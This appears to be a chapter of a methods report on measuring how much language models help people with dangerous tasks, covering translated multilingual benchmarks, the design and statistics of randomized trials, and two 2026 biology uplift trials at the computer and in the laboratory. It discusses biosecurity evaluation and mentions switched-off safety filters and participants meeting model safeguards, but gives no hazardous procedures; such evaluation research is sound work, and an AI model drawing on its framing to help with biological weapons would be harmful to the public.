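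But a lower score in a language doesn't have to mean less uplift in it. Suppose that a student can answer 60% of a set of questions with a search engine in English and 90% with a model. In Swahili, where there is less to find online, she manages 20% with a search engine and 75% with the model. The model is worse in Swahili, but it adds 55 percentage points there and only 30 in English. (The numbers are invented, but nobody can rule out this pattern from the model's scores alone.)

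### What translated tests miss

Many multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones, and part of an apparent gap in scores between languages can come from the translation. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in translations of English tests into European languages by the translation service DeepL. In a French question about morals, the answer "wrong" had become *faux*, which means factually false. A question about stopping distance had become one about stopping time in Danish. A Slovenian arithmetic problem had metres instead of feet, so the calculation no longer worked. In these examples, models answered the English question correctly but got the translated one wrong.

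Thellmann and colleagues estimate that models score about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with translation errors, after controlling for whether the model could answer in English. The errors hardly change the models' ranking, so the test is probably still useful for choosing between two models. It is less reliable for measuring how much worse a model is in Danish than in English.

Other researchers have found that translated tests overestimate performance in low-resource languages, perhaps because translated sentences keep some of their English phrasing. The Frontier Model Forum adds that if the English questions have leaked into a model's training data, the translations may be contaminated as well. The model could then answer correctly in Estonian because it had memorized the answers in English.

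An American exam still has American content after a perfect translation. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 models on translated questions and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where the local test covered school and professional subjects, the two kinds of test ranked models very similarly. The highest rank correlation was 0.89, meaning about 94% of pairs of models came out in the same order. For a test of facts about Sweden, the correlation was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs. After allowing for model size and general command of Swedish, the translated score added no significant information about how well a model knew Swedish facts. The Swedish facts test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain some of the difference.

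The 98.5% for Yoruba therefore suggests that a Yoruba speaker can get help with chemistry or algebra almost as reliably as an English speaker, but it is much weaker evidence about help with a Nigerian tax form.

### Measuring uplift in each language

For dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum argues that multilingual tests should measure user uplift rather than just policy compliance. A compliance test checks whether a model refuses requests that a policy prohibits. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, for example, counts any reply that addresses a high-risk request as a failure to refuse, even if the reply is wrong. An uplift test has to establish whether the reply helps users get materially further than they could have otherwise. If a model answers a prohibited question in poor Swahili with a fact from the first page of search results, it fails the compliance test but gives the user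 almost no uplift.

The Frontier Model Forum wants subject experts to help design such tests, and wants the tests to build on studies with people rather than fixed questions and answers. The baseline should be specific to the language, so testers need to know what a web search in that language turns up. English-only tests can miss knowledge that exists mainly in other languages. A reply that looks low-risk elsewhere may also really help an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

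Automatic grading can also be unreliable in some languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, and language models acting as graders differed substantially from human experts in several of them. The largest gaps were in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese is a high-resource language, so testers can't assume that an automatic grader works in every language the model writes fluently. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating graders separately in each language and reporting results by language instead of as one total.

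These are good recommendations, but following them would be expensive. Each language needs its own baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few people combine native fluency with expertise in a field such as radiological weapons. Tests of the model alone will probably remain the main evidence for most languages.

### What a score can rule out

A low score can rule out some kinds of uplift. If a model fails nearly every troubleshooting question despite good elicitation, it can't be a reliable source of those answers for a novice. This conclusion applies only to that model and the knowledge tested. It doesn't hold if the score was low because of refusals, a formatting error or a bad translation. It is also weaker for skilled users, who may catch the model's mistakes and get better results with it than it gets alone.

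A high score shows that a person can get correct answers from the model by asking roughly as the tester did. However good the questions are, the test can't show whether a novice would get those answers, use them properly or have failed without them, because it involves no users.

In virology, model-only tests no longer provide much reassurance, because leading models now outscore every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Model-only tests can still reveal limits in some languages. In the round-trip translation test, OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B averaged 27.8 out of 100 on low-resource languages. Someone with only that model is unlikely to get dependable translations into those languages, although someone with Gemini-3-Flash might.

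## How a trial with human participants is built and what can go wrong

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with human participants in unusual detail. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

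Most trials are harder to learn from because researchers publish few details or none, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who run them. They approached 53 practitioners and spoke to 16, who described 16 studies in all, 15 of them randomized trials. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Nobody expected to publish the results of three studies. The interviews produced a list of nine recurring problems. The list may be incomplete, because 14 of the practitioners worked at American institutions and only one at an AI company. RAND also issued the findings as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), in a series it uses to get informal peer review.

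### Choosing a task

Trials of dangerous skills use safe substitute tasks. Hong and colleagues studied reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They split it into separate tasks, such as keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA, and used unrelated, harmless materials in each. Participants received a goal but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so the trial did not measure how hard it is to obtain a laboratory and its contents.

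*Measurement* is the first of the nine problems. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study worried that its simulated network might not resemble a real one closely enough for the measured uplift to matter. Another pointed out that a study has to restrict participants to a few routes to the goal. A model that doesn't help people guess passwords may still help them write a convincing email to the person who knows the password.

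Vaccaro and colleagues propose first placing tasks on a common map of similarities and testing whether performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest that it should explain at least a quarter of the variation. This low bar would weed out substitutes that predict nothing, but it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the final step from harmless tasks to a harmful one remains an assumption.

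A single pass-or-fail score also does not show where the model helped. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. It also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories.

### Recruiting and randomizing

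The people researchers most want to study may be impossible to recruit. Misuse trials, for example, can't recruit terrorists, so they enrol students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. Cost causes a milder version of this problem. One practitioner studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

Even suitable people may refuse to join a trial if they might have to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem in an experiment on how much AI tools speed up software developers (METR, 2026). A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, their absence makes it look less useful than it is, and METR thinks this probably happened. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also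 have changed who took part.

Participants also differ in *AI literacy*, or how well they can use the tools. One practitioner expected little uplift for a complete beginner, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to arms. This made the arms more alike, but it also means the result describes people with that training. Use in the AI arm still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

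Randomization is the easiest step to do well. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, and the study staff couldn't see the list of assignments. Randomizing within levels of experience makes it less likely that most of the skilled users end up in one arm by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends also randomizing within levels of subject expertise.

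### Keeping the arms apart

The researchers next decide what participants in the arm without AI may use. Hong and colleagues allowed search engines, videos, textbooks and databases, but blocked every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines display. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them, and they couldn't use email or messaging.

These rules make the comparison clean, but they also illustrate the *controls* problem. By 2025, most people's internet access included AI summaries. A real novice can also ask someone for advice, so banning contact with other people probably lowers the baseline. The trial therefore measures what language models add to written sources rather than to a person's ordinary resources.

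*Interference* occurs when the arms don't stay separate. Control participants may use AI secretly, or learn a trick from a friend in the other arm. Hong and colleagues supplied restricted laptops and phones and put the arms in separate rooms, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported occasional AI use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. More secret use would make AI's measured benefit too small. Suppose AI raises success from 40% to 65%, but a fifth of the control arm uses it secretly and benefits fully. The control arm's success rate is then 45%, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points instead of 25.

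The AI arm can change during a trial too, which is a problem of *intervention fidelity*. In one cybersecurity study, a model that used to run code and install software began refusing more often after an update, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If a change reaches all users at the same time, the comparison between arms is still fair, but the trial then measures the effect of access to a changing product. Hong and colleagues chose to accept this, giving participants new models as developers released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended.

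There is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants always know whether they have one, and part of the measured effect may come from their expectations. These *expectancy effects* can raise the measured effect if control participants lose heart, or lower it if they try harder to prove that they don't need AI. Kelly and colleagues recommend giving both arms the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the control arm. This removes differences in the interface, but participants can still tell whether they have AI.

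### Scoring, analysing and reporting

The people who score the results can work blind even if the participants can't. Hong and colleagues gave each participant a code, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples. Staff then tested samples from both arms in mixed batches. When people grade written work, Kelly and colleagues suggest removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and checking that different graders agree.

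Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any data, because one of a dozen outcomes will often look impressive by chance. They should also analyse everyone they randomized, including people who quit. If the weakest control participants quit and are left out of the analysis, the control arm looks stronger than it was and the measured uplift shrinks. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not having completed the tasks.

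The last two of the nine problems affect readers. *Documentation* often has too little detail for them to tell what participants did. One practitioner complained that developers' reports may leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned a project. *Interpretation* is difficult even with good documentation, because a trial measures one set of models, used by one group of people, at one time. Those deciding whether to release a model usually want to know what users will be able to do over the next few years, as they get better at using AI.

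Repeating the trial for every new model would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, based on how the two were related in earlier trials, and running new trials as spot checks. This would require far more trials than researchers have published so far, and those trials would have to use similar tasks.

### Remedies

Paskov and colleagues rate how far each of the nine problems comes from the nature of language models. They consider only one, intervention fidelity, to be new. Four have precedents in older trials, but the usual remedies aren't enough. For the other four, established methods still mostly work.

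| Problem | How specific to language models | Remedies that practitioners proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Familiar, but more common or severe | Shared libraries of tasks; scores for sub-tasks |
| Controls | Usual remedies fall short | Standard control conditions for common settings |
| Recruitment | Familiar, but more common or severe | Studying products that companies release in stages |
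| AI literacy | Usual remedies fall short | Training; randomizing within levels of experience |
| Intervention fidelity | New | Fixed model versions, guaranteed by the developer |
| Interference | Usual remedies fall short | Blocking and monitoring; an amnesty for participants who admit cheating |
| Expectancy effects | Usual remedies fall short | Blind scoring; later analysis of usage logs |
| Documentation | Familiar, but more common or severe | Full details for vetted readers only |
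| Interpretation | Familiar, but more common or severe | Stating in advance what each result would imply |

The remedies can conflict. A fixed model version makes the comparison cleaner but the results harder to apply, because people may have moved on to another model by the time the study is published. It also needs the developer's cooperation. An amnesty is easy to offer and needs nobody's permission, but the researchers must then decide what to do with the people who confess. Excluding them undoes some of the randomization, so it is safer to report the result both with and without them, as Hong and colleagues did.

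### How strong the evidence should be

Kelly and colleagues turn advice of this kind into a checklist of 33 guidelines under five principles. Researchers should measure the ability they claim to measure (construct validity), show that AI caused the difference (internal validity), and state which people and settings the result applies to (external validity). Their statistics should be strong enough to support their claims, and other researchers should be able to see and check what they did. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that small teams may lack the resources to follow them.

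The most demanding guideline concerns the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For new claims that AI caused something, Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.005. They allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

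Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims about AI, of which 100 are true, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. They will find about 80 of the true effects. With a significance threshold of 0.05, they will also report about 45 false ones, more than a third of all their positive results. With the stricter threshold of 0.005, they will report only four or five. This is a large benefit in a young field, where one early result can shape many later studies.

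But the stricter threshold requires more participants, especially if success is rare. The chance of detecting a true effect is called *power*. Let p₀ and p₁ be the success rates without and with AI, and p̄ their average. The usual normal approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the power. For a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, z₁ is 1.645 at the 0.05 threshold. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842.

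In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks. Suppose the true rate with AI were 20%. Then p̄ is 0.133, the first term in the brackets is 1.645 × 0.480 = 0.790, and the second is 0.842 × 0.471 = 0.396. The square of their sum is 1.407, and dividing this by 0.134² gives 78 people per arm. The trial had about 77 per arm, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 20%, roughly a tripling, but would probably not have detected a doubling.

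Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per arm give 90% power. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. Their own later calculation, which roughly agrees with the one above, gives 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

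The same formula shows the cost of the stricter threshold, again with a one-sided test and 80% power:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm at 0.05 | People per arm at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% (fivefold) | 27 | 52 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (threefold) | 80 | 150 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twofold) | 250 | 480 |
| 1% | 2% (twofold) | 1,830 | 3,450 |

These figures are approximate, and the smallest are the least reliable, because 27 people with a 6.6% success rate produce only about two successes. Hong and colleagues switched to an exact test for this reason. Small trials of rare outcomes also tend to miss an effect or exaggerate it. In this trial, 5 of the 76 control participants succeeded, so the 77 people with AI would have needed at least 13 successes for the exact test to show a significant increase at the 0.05 level, and 18 at the 0.005 level. Any significant increase would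 therefore have appeared to be at least 2.6-fold, even if the true effect was smaller.

Whether a threshold of 0.005 is practical depends on the smallest effect that matters. If only a fivefold rise is worrying, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' example, a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' is large enough even at this stricter threshold. If a doubling matters, as it could for a catastrophic harm, the trial would need about 960 people. Each of Hong and colleagues' participants had 39 four-hour sessions, so a trial with 960 people on that schedule would take about 150,000 hours of attendance. For an outcome with a 1% baseline, a laboratory trial of this kind is impractical at either threshold.

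Vaccaro and colleagues instead argue that missing a real danger is worse in safety research than raising a false alarm, so trials should keep the 0.05 threshold and have at least 95% power. This requires nearly the same number of participants as a threshold of 0.005 with 80% power, so the disagreement is less about money than about which error is more important to avoid.

Both positions make sense for different claims. A claim that AI doubles productivity should meet the strict threshold, but a claim that a model is safe shouldn't rely on it, because a stricter threshold makes it easier to find "no significant effect". A safety claim needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a limit chosen in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this test for all non-significant results, and Kelly and colleagues suggest considering it when researchers expect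 little or no effect.

Researchers can also get more information from each participant. Hong and colleagues recorded how far participants got in each task as well as whether they finished, which distinguishes someone who failed at the last step from someone who never began. But partial progress is less relevant than completion, because ten people can each get halfway to making a virus without any of them making one.

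### How trials distort language uplift

A trial can mismeasure language uplift because of whom it admits. Hong and colleagues required participants to know enough English to follow written technical and safety protocols, and Kelly and colleagues list language tests among the ways to screen participants. The English requirement is sensible in a laboratory, where people who misread a safety rule can get hurt, but it excludes many of the people whom a translation would help most.

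In the earlier invented example comparing language groups, AI raised success by 10 percentage points for first-language users and 25 for second-language users. A trial in which 90% of participants are first-language users would measure an average uplift of 11.5 points. That figure would be accurate for the participants but 6 points too low for a population split evenly between the groups, where the average uplift is 17.5 points.

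Admitting second-language users to a trial with English instructions can instead inflate the measured uplift. The AI arm can ask the chatbot to translate the instructions, while the control arm may misunderstand what to do. This barrier comes from the trial itself, since someone pursuing her own goal already knows what she wants. Suppose clearer instructions would have raised the control arm's success rate from 40% to 45% and left the AI arm at 65%. Then 5 of the 25 points of measured uplift come from the unclear instructions. To avoid this, researchers can translate the instructions and check before randomization that everyone understands them. A fluent speaker should review the translation, given how easily translation errors spoil benchmark questions.

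Participants who have to work in English may also use the model in English, which is usually its best language. The trial's results then overstate how well the model would serve them in Swahili or Telugu.

Scoring causes the most difficult distortion. Suppose graders add 6 points to any laboratory plan written in good English, and plans average 40 points out of 100 without AI and 50 with it. If only the plans written with AI are in good English, just 4 of the 10 extra points reflect better biology. Blind scoring doesn't solve this, because graders still see the prose, which may even reveal which plans had help from AI. The bias could also favour worse prose, as it seemed to in Armstrong's 1980 experiment.

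Good English is much less likely to bias the measurement of physical outcomes, such as the living cells that a machine counted in Hong and colleagues' trial. For written work, graders can use a checklist of specific facts and steps, or an editor can bring all the answers to the same standard of English before scoring. But editing would be wrong in a trial of job applications or phishing emails, where the prose helps the attempt succeed. Editing the control arm's texts would erase the uplift that the trial is meant to measure.

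Even without these biases, comparing the gains of two language groups takes many participants. In the invented example, detecting the extra gain of 15 points with 80% power in a one-sided test at 0.05 takes about 250 people in each of the four groups, or 1,000 in all. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants.

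## Trials in biology, on the computer and in the laboratory

The first biology trials with language models tested planning rather than laboratory work. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. The plans made with a model were not significantly more workable. OpenAI's trial of the same year, by Patwardhan and colleagues, compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet, and found only a mild uplift.

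Researchers have since given participants stronger models, often several at a time, and checked the results against answer keys or physical samples. Two such trials from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues reported that models made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems at a computer. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain from using models when novices worked in a laboratory.

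### On the computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English or psychology, answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. The eight task sets included the Virology Capabilities Test. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question on that test to 13 hours for a virology design task. Participants with AI access could use several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

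The ten people in the first group alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. This prevents differences in ability between people from skewing the comparison. However, people can use what they learned from a model in later tasks without one, which may have made the measured uplift too small. In the second group, the researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one condition.

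Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but they label the interval as one for an *odds ratio*, and 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, which fits the reported rise, while multiplying the success rate itself by 4.16 would give 21%. Converted to success rates, the interval runs from about 12% to 27% with models, or roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times the rate without them.

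The gain varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments by computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

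Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores existed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only the internet, without language models, and at most half an hour per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The results therefore don't show how the two groups would compare if both had models or the same amount of time.

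On most of the task sets, a model alone scored higher than novices using models. In molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, experts 32.5% and a model alone 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, novices with models scored 42.2% and a model alone 60.5%. Novices may have scored lower partly because they chose weaker models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, handled only a third of their messages. They may also have doubted the models too much. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more tended to score higher.

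Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception, as novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. A few participants found the questions posted in full online, which may also explain the result and led the researchers to stop collecting data on this test early. The sample was small, with 18 questions and one participant per question.

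The result depends heavily on a few people, because the same ten participants supplied all the answers to the six written task sets. Some had experience in testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. The researchers relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and one person's notes mention "past wet lab work". These limitations seem unlikely to account for a gain of 20 or 30 percentage points, but they make it less certain how large the gain would be for other people.

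Models also didn't make participants good judges of their own answers. People who were completely confident in an answer averaged about 45% accuracy with models and 35% without. Someone with a model who acted on every answer she was sure of would still be wrong more than half the time, and in a laboratory those mistakes could waste weeks.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure comes from participants' free-text notes, which a language model sorted into categories. The suggested questions for those notes didn't ask directly about refusals, so a participant who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty.

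### In the laboratory

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, compares biology benchmarks to a driving manual, since memorizing the manual doesn't necessarily make someone a good driver. One of the people who ran the trial, whose account METR (2026) published, wanted to know whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

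The main outcome was completion of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. In the arm with models, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the arm with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

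When they chose the size of the trial, Hong and colleagues had written down the success rates they expected for these three tasks. The table sets those against the results, and adds the two tasks outside the core sequence:

| Task | Expected: internet only / with models | Observed: internet only / with models | Observed risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | no estimate | 77.6% / 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
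| Cell culture | 53% / 58% | 55.3% / 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18.4% / 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% / 63% | 11.8% / 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | no estimate | 6.6% / 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The researchers expected models to help most with cloning and hardly at all with cell culture, but the trial showed a gain of almost 14 percentage points in cell culture and none in cloning. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core sequence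 were 12% without models and 27% with them.

The cell-culture result is the best evidence of a benefit on any single task. Half of the participants with models had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 in the internet arm. Successful participants typically needed three attempts with models and four without. The difference in final success rates is not quite significant (P = 0.059). It is significant (P = 0.025) among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, but leaving people out gives up some of the protection of randomization. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If models had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. The result is suggestive, but a second trial would be needed to confirm it.

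Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, using the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowing for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

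Participants with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so an early lead carries over into later steps. A separate analysis for each task put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%. The first recorded step was reporting that one had started, so part of the advantage is that people with models were more willing to begin.

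Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that models had helped them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models, since both arms reported similar effort and frustration. But people in the AI arm may also have needed less help as they learned the techniques, and people in the internet arm may have found it easy to imagine that a tool they didn't have would solve their problems.

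Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The votes for AI may have been split, because participants could use models from three companies. The result still makes sense for skills that people learn by watching, since a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which a written explanation can only describe.

### Why the results differ

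Manual skill is surely part of the reason the two trials differed, but the results for individual tasks don't fit well with the simplest explanation, that models help with text and not with manual skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Yet models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on clean technique and on judging cells by eye, skills that novices traditionally learn from a mentor. Participants with models also needed fewer attempts at pipetting, typically five instead of eight. Models didn't help with cloning, although much of the difficulty there lay in analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, which people do at a desk.

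The baseline explains some of the difference. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture without AI, so no tool could have multiplied that success rate by more than 1.8. Without models, novices scored only 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves room for a twentyfold increase. Even specialists struggle to look up the answers to that test, while cell culture is a common technique with plenty of instructional material online. Models help most where search engines do badly, and a test of hard-to-find knowledge contains only such cases.

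The laboratory trial also had a much more demanding main outcome, because participants had to succeed at three tasks. Only 12 people in the AI arm and 14 in the internet arm completed cloning, so no more than that could succeed overall, however well they did at the other two tasks. A benefit in cell culture could therefore almost disappear from the main result. If twice as many people in the AI arm had completed cloning, and the same third of them had also completed the other tasks, 8 of 77 (10.4%) would have succeeded overall instead of 4.

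Differences in elicitation may matter too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish or an instrument reading might have helped a model find the problem. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need more than the four hours of training they received. But people who used models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, which the researchers take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. This evidence is weak, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

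Comparing the trials suggests that how people use a model can matter as much as the subject. In the computer trial, models raised scores on a DNA-fragment design task from 17% to 78%. In the laboratory trial, models often gave participants wrong sequences for cloning. One possible explanation is that the computer trial's participants were programmers doing a coding task, and a program can process a long sequence exactly, while a chatbot writing it out may introduce errors. However, the tasks were different, and only about 15 people did the design task.

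On the same scale, the two estimates are closer than the headline results of "four times" and "nothing" suggest. The computer trial's interval runs from a ratio of roughly 2.4 to 5.3, and the pooled laboratory estimate's from 0.74 to 2.62. These ranges barely overlap, so the effect probably does differ between computer and laboratory tasks.

### What the laboratory result can support

One conclusion people have drawn from the laboratory trial is that models gave a small but real benefit, which the trial was too small to confirm. The pooled estimate, the faster progress in cell culture and the lead in intermediate steps all support this. However, these results are not independent, because they come from the same people in the same eight weeks. If the AI arm happened to include a few more of the capable participants, all three would have improved.

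A more cautious conclusion is that the trial had too little statistical power to show much about its main outcome, the one that matters most. It had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But a very large effect, such as a model turning most novices into competent virologists, would have been obvious even in a trial of this size. If the assumptions of the pooled analysis are right, there is only about a 2.5% probability that the multiplier for a typical task is above 2.62.

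Both conclusions concern the models of mid-2025, which limits how far they apply now. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. They point to newer systems trained specifically for biology, which make fewer errors in analysing sequences. If wrong sequences held people back in cloning, better models could remove that obstacle even if people's manual skills stayed the same. More people would then reach the stages where manual skill is the main limit, but this trial can't show how many of them would succeed.

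Some conditions of the trial also made success easier than it would be outside it, and others made it harder. The supplied laboratory and the division into separate tasks gave participants an advantage over someone working alone, and the researchers had switched off the safety filters that might have blocked some requests. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for advice, whereas a determined person outside the trial could take a year and find a collaborator.

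The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little with laboratory work. They could have doubled novices' success rate, but a much larger effect was unlikely. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

### Smaller trials by developers and governments

Developers run their own trials before releasing models, but most are too small to settle how far the models lower barriers. Zhang and colleagues describe trials by Anthropic in which novices worked on acquiring biological weapons, with Claude 3.7 and later with Claude 4. The trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. According to the same paper, earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants and usually tested one model at a time.

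Hands-on trials have been even rarer. Hong and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and a team that ran a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. They describe such studies as either short or very small, with ten participants or fewer.

A trial with ten people can detect only very large effects on a pass-or-fail outcome. If five people have a model and five don't, and three succeed with it while nobody succeeds without it, the one-sided P-value is 0.08. It would take a fourth success with the model to bring the P-value below 0.05. A small trial can still help researchers find out where people get stuck or test whether a larger trial is feasible. It can't show that a model is safe, because two groups of five would usually show no significant difference even if the model doubled the chance of success.

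### How much of the help was help with language

Neither trial included a group whose tool could help only with language, so the researchers couldn't separate help with language from help with knowledge. Participants in the computer trial answered most of the written task sets by selecting options, and the laboratory trial measured physical results, so writing well could raise scores little or not at all. Any language uplift therefore came mainly from help with reading and understanding.

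Some participants needed help understanding concepts. In the computer trial, one person without a model wrote that the available sources were "far too complex for me to understand" and that a model could have simplified the terms. Another watched a whole video course to learn what an algorithm did. In 35% of responses, people with models named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, compared with 25% for finding information.

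The help people find most useful may not be the help that raises their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimate that participants with models corrected major errors 37 percentage points more often (interval 6 to 67), but found no significant increase in how often participants explained their own reasoning. They suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the gain than explanation does. This ranking is tentative because the interval is wide and a language model did the classifying.

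The long virology design task was the only task set on which models made no significant difference, and the only one for which participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this turned the task from finding the relevant literature into interpreting a paper. If so, the result suggests that models helped with the other tasks more by finding knowledge than by explaining it. But the people who did this task had technical training, so they may have needed less help with reading than the ten who answered the written questions. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

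In the laboratory, models gave good instructions but were unreliable on exact details. Hong and colleagues found from the chat logs that participants could get step-by-step guidance for cell culture but had trouble with cloning, where models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than those in the internet arm, apparently because clear explanations helped them start, but they were no more likely to request the right materials.

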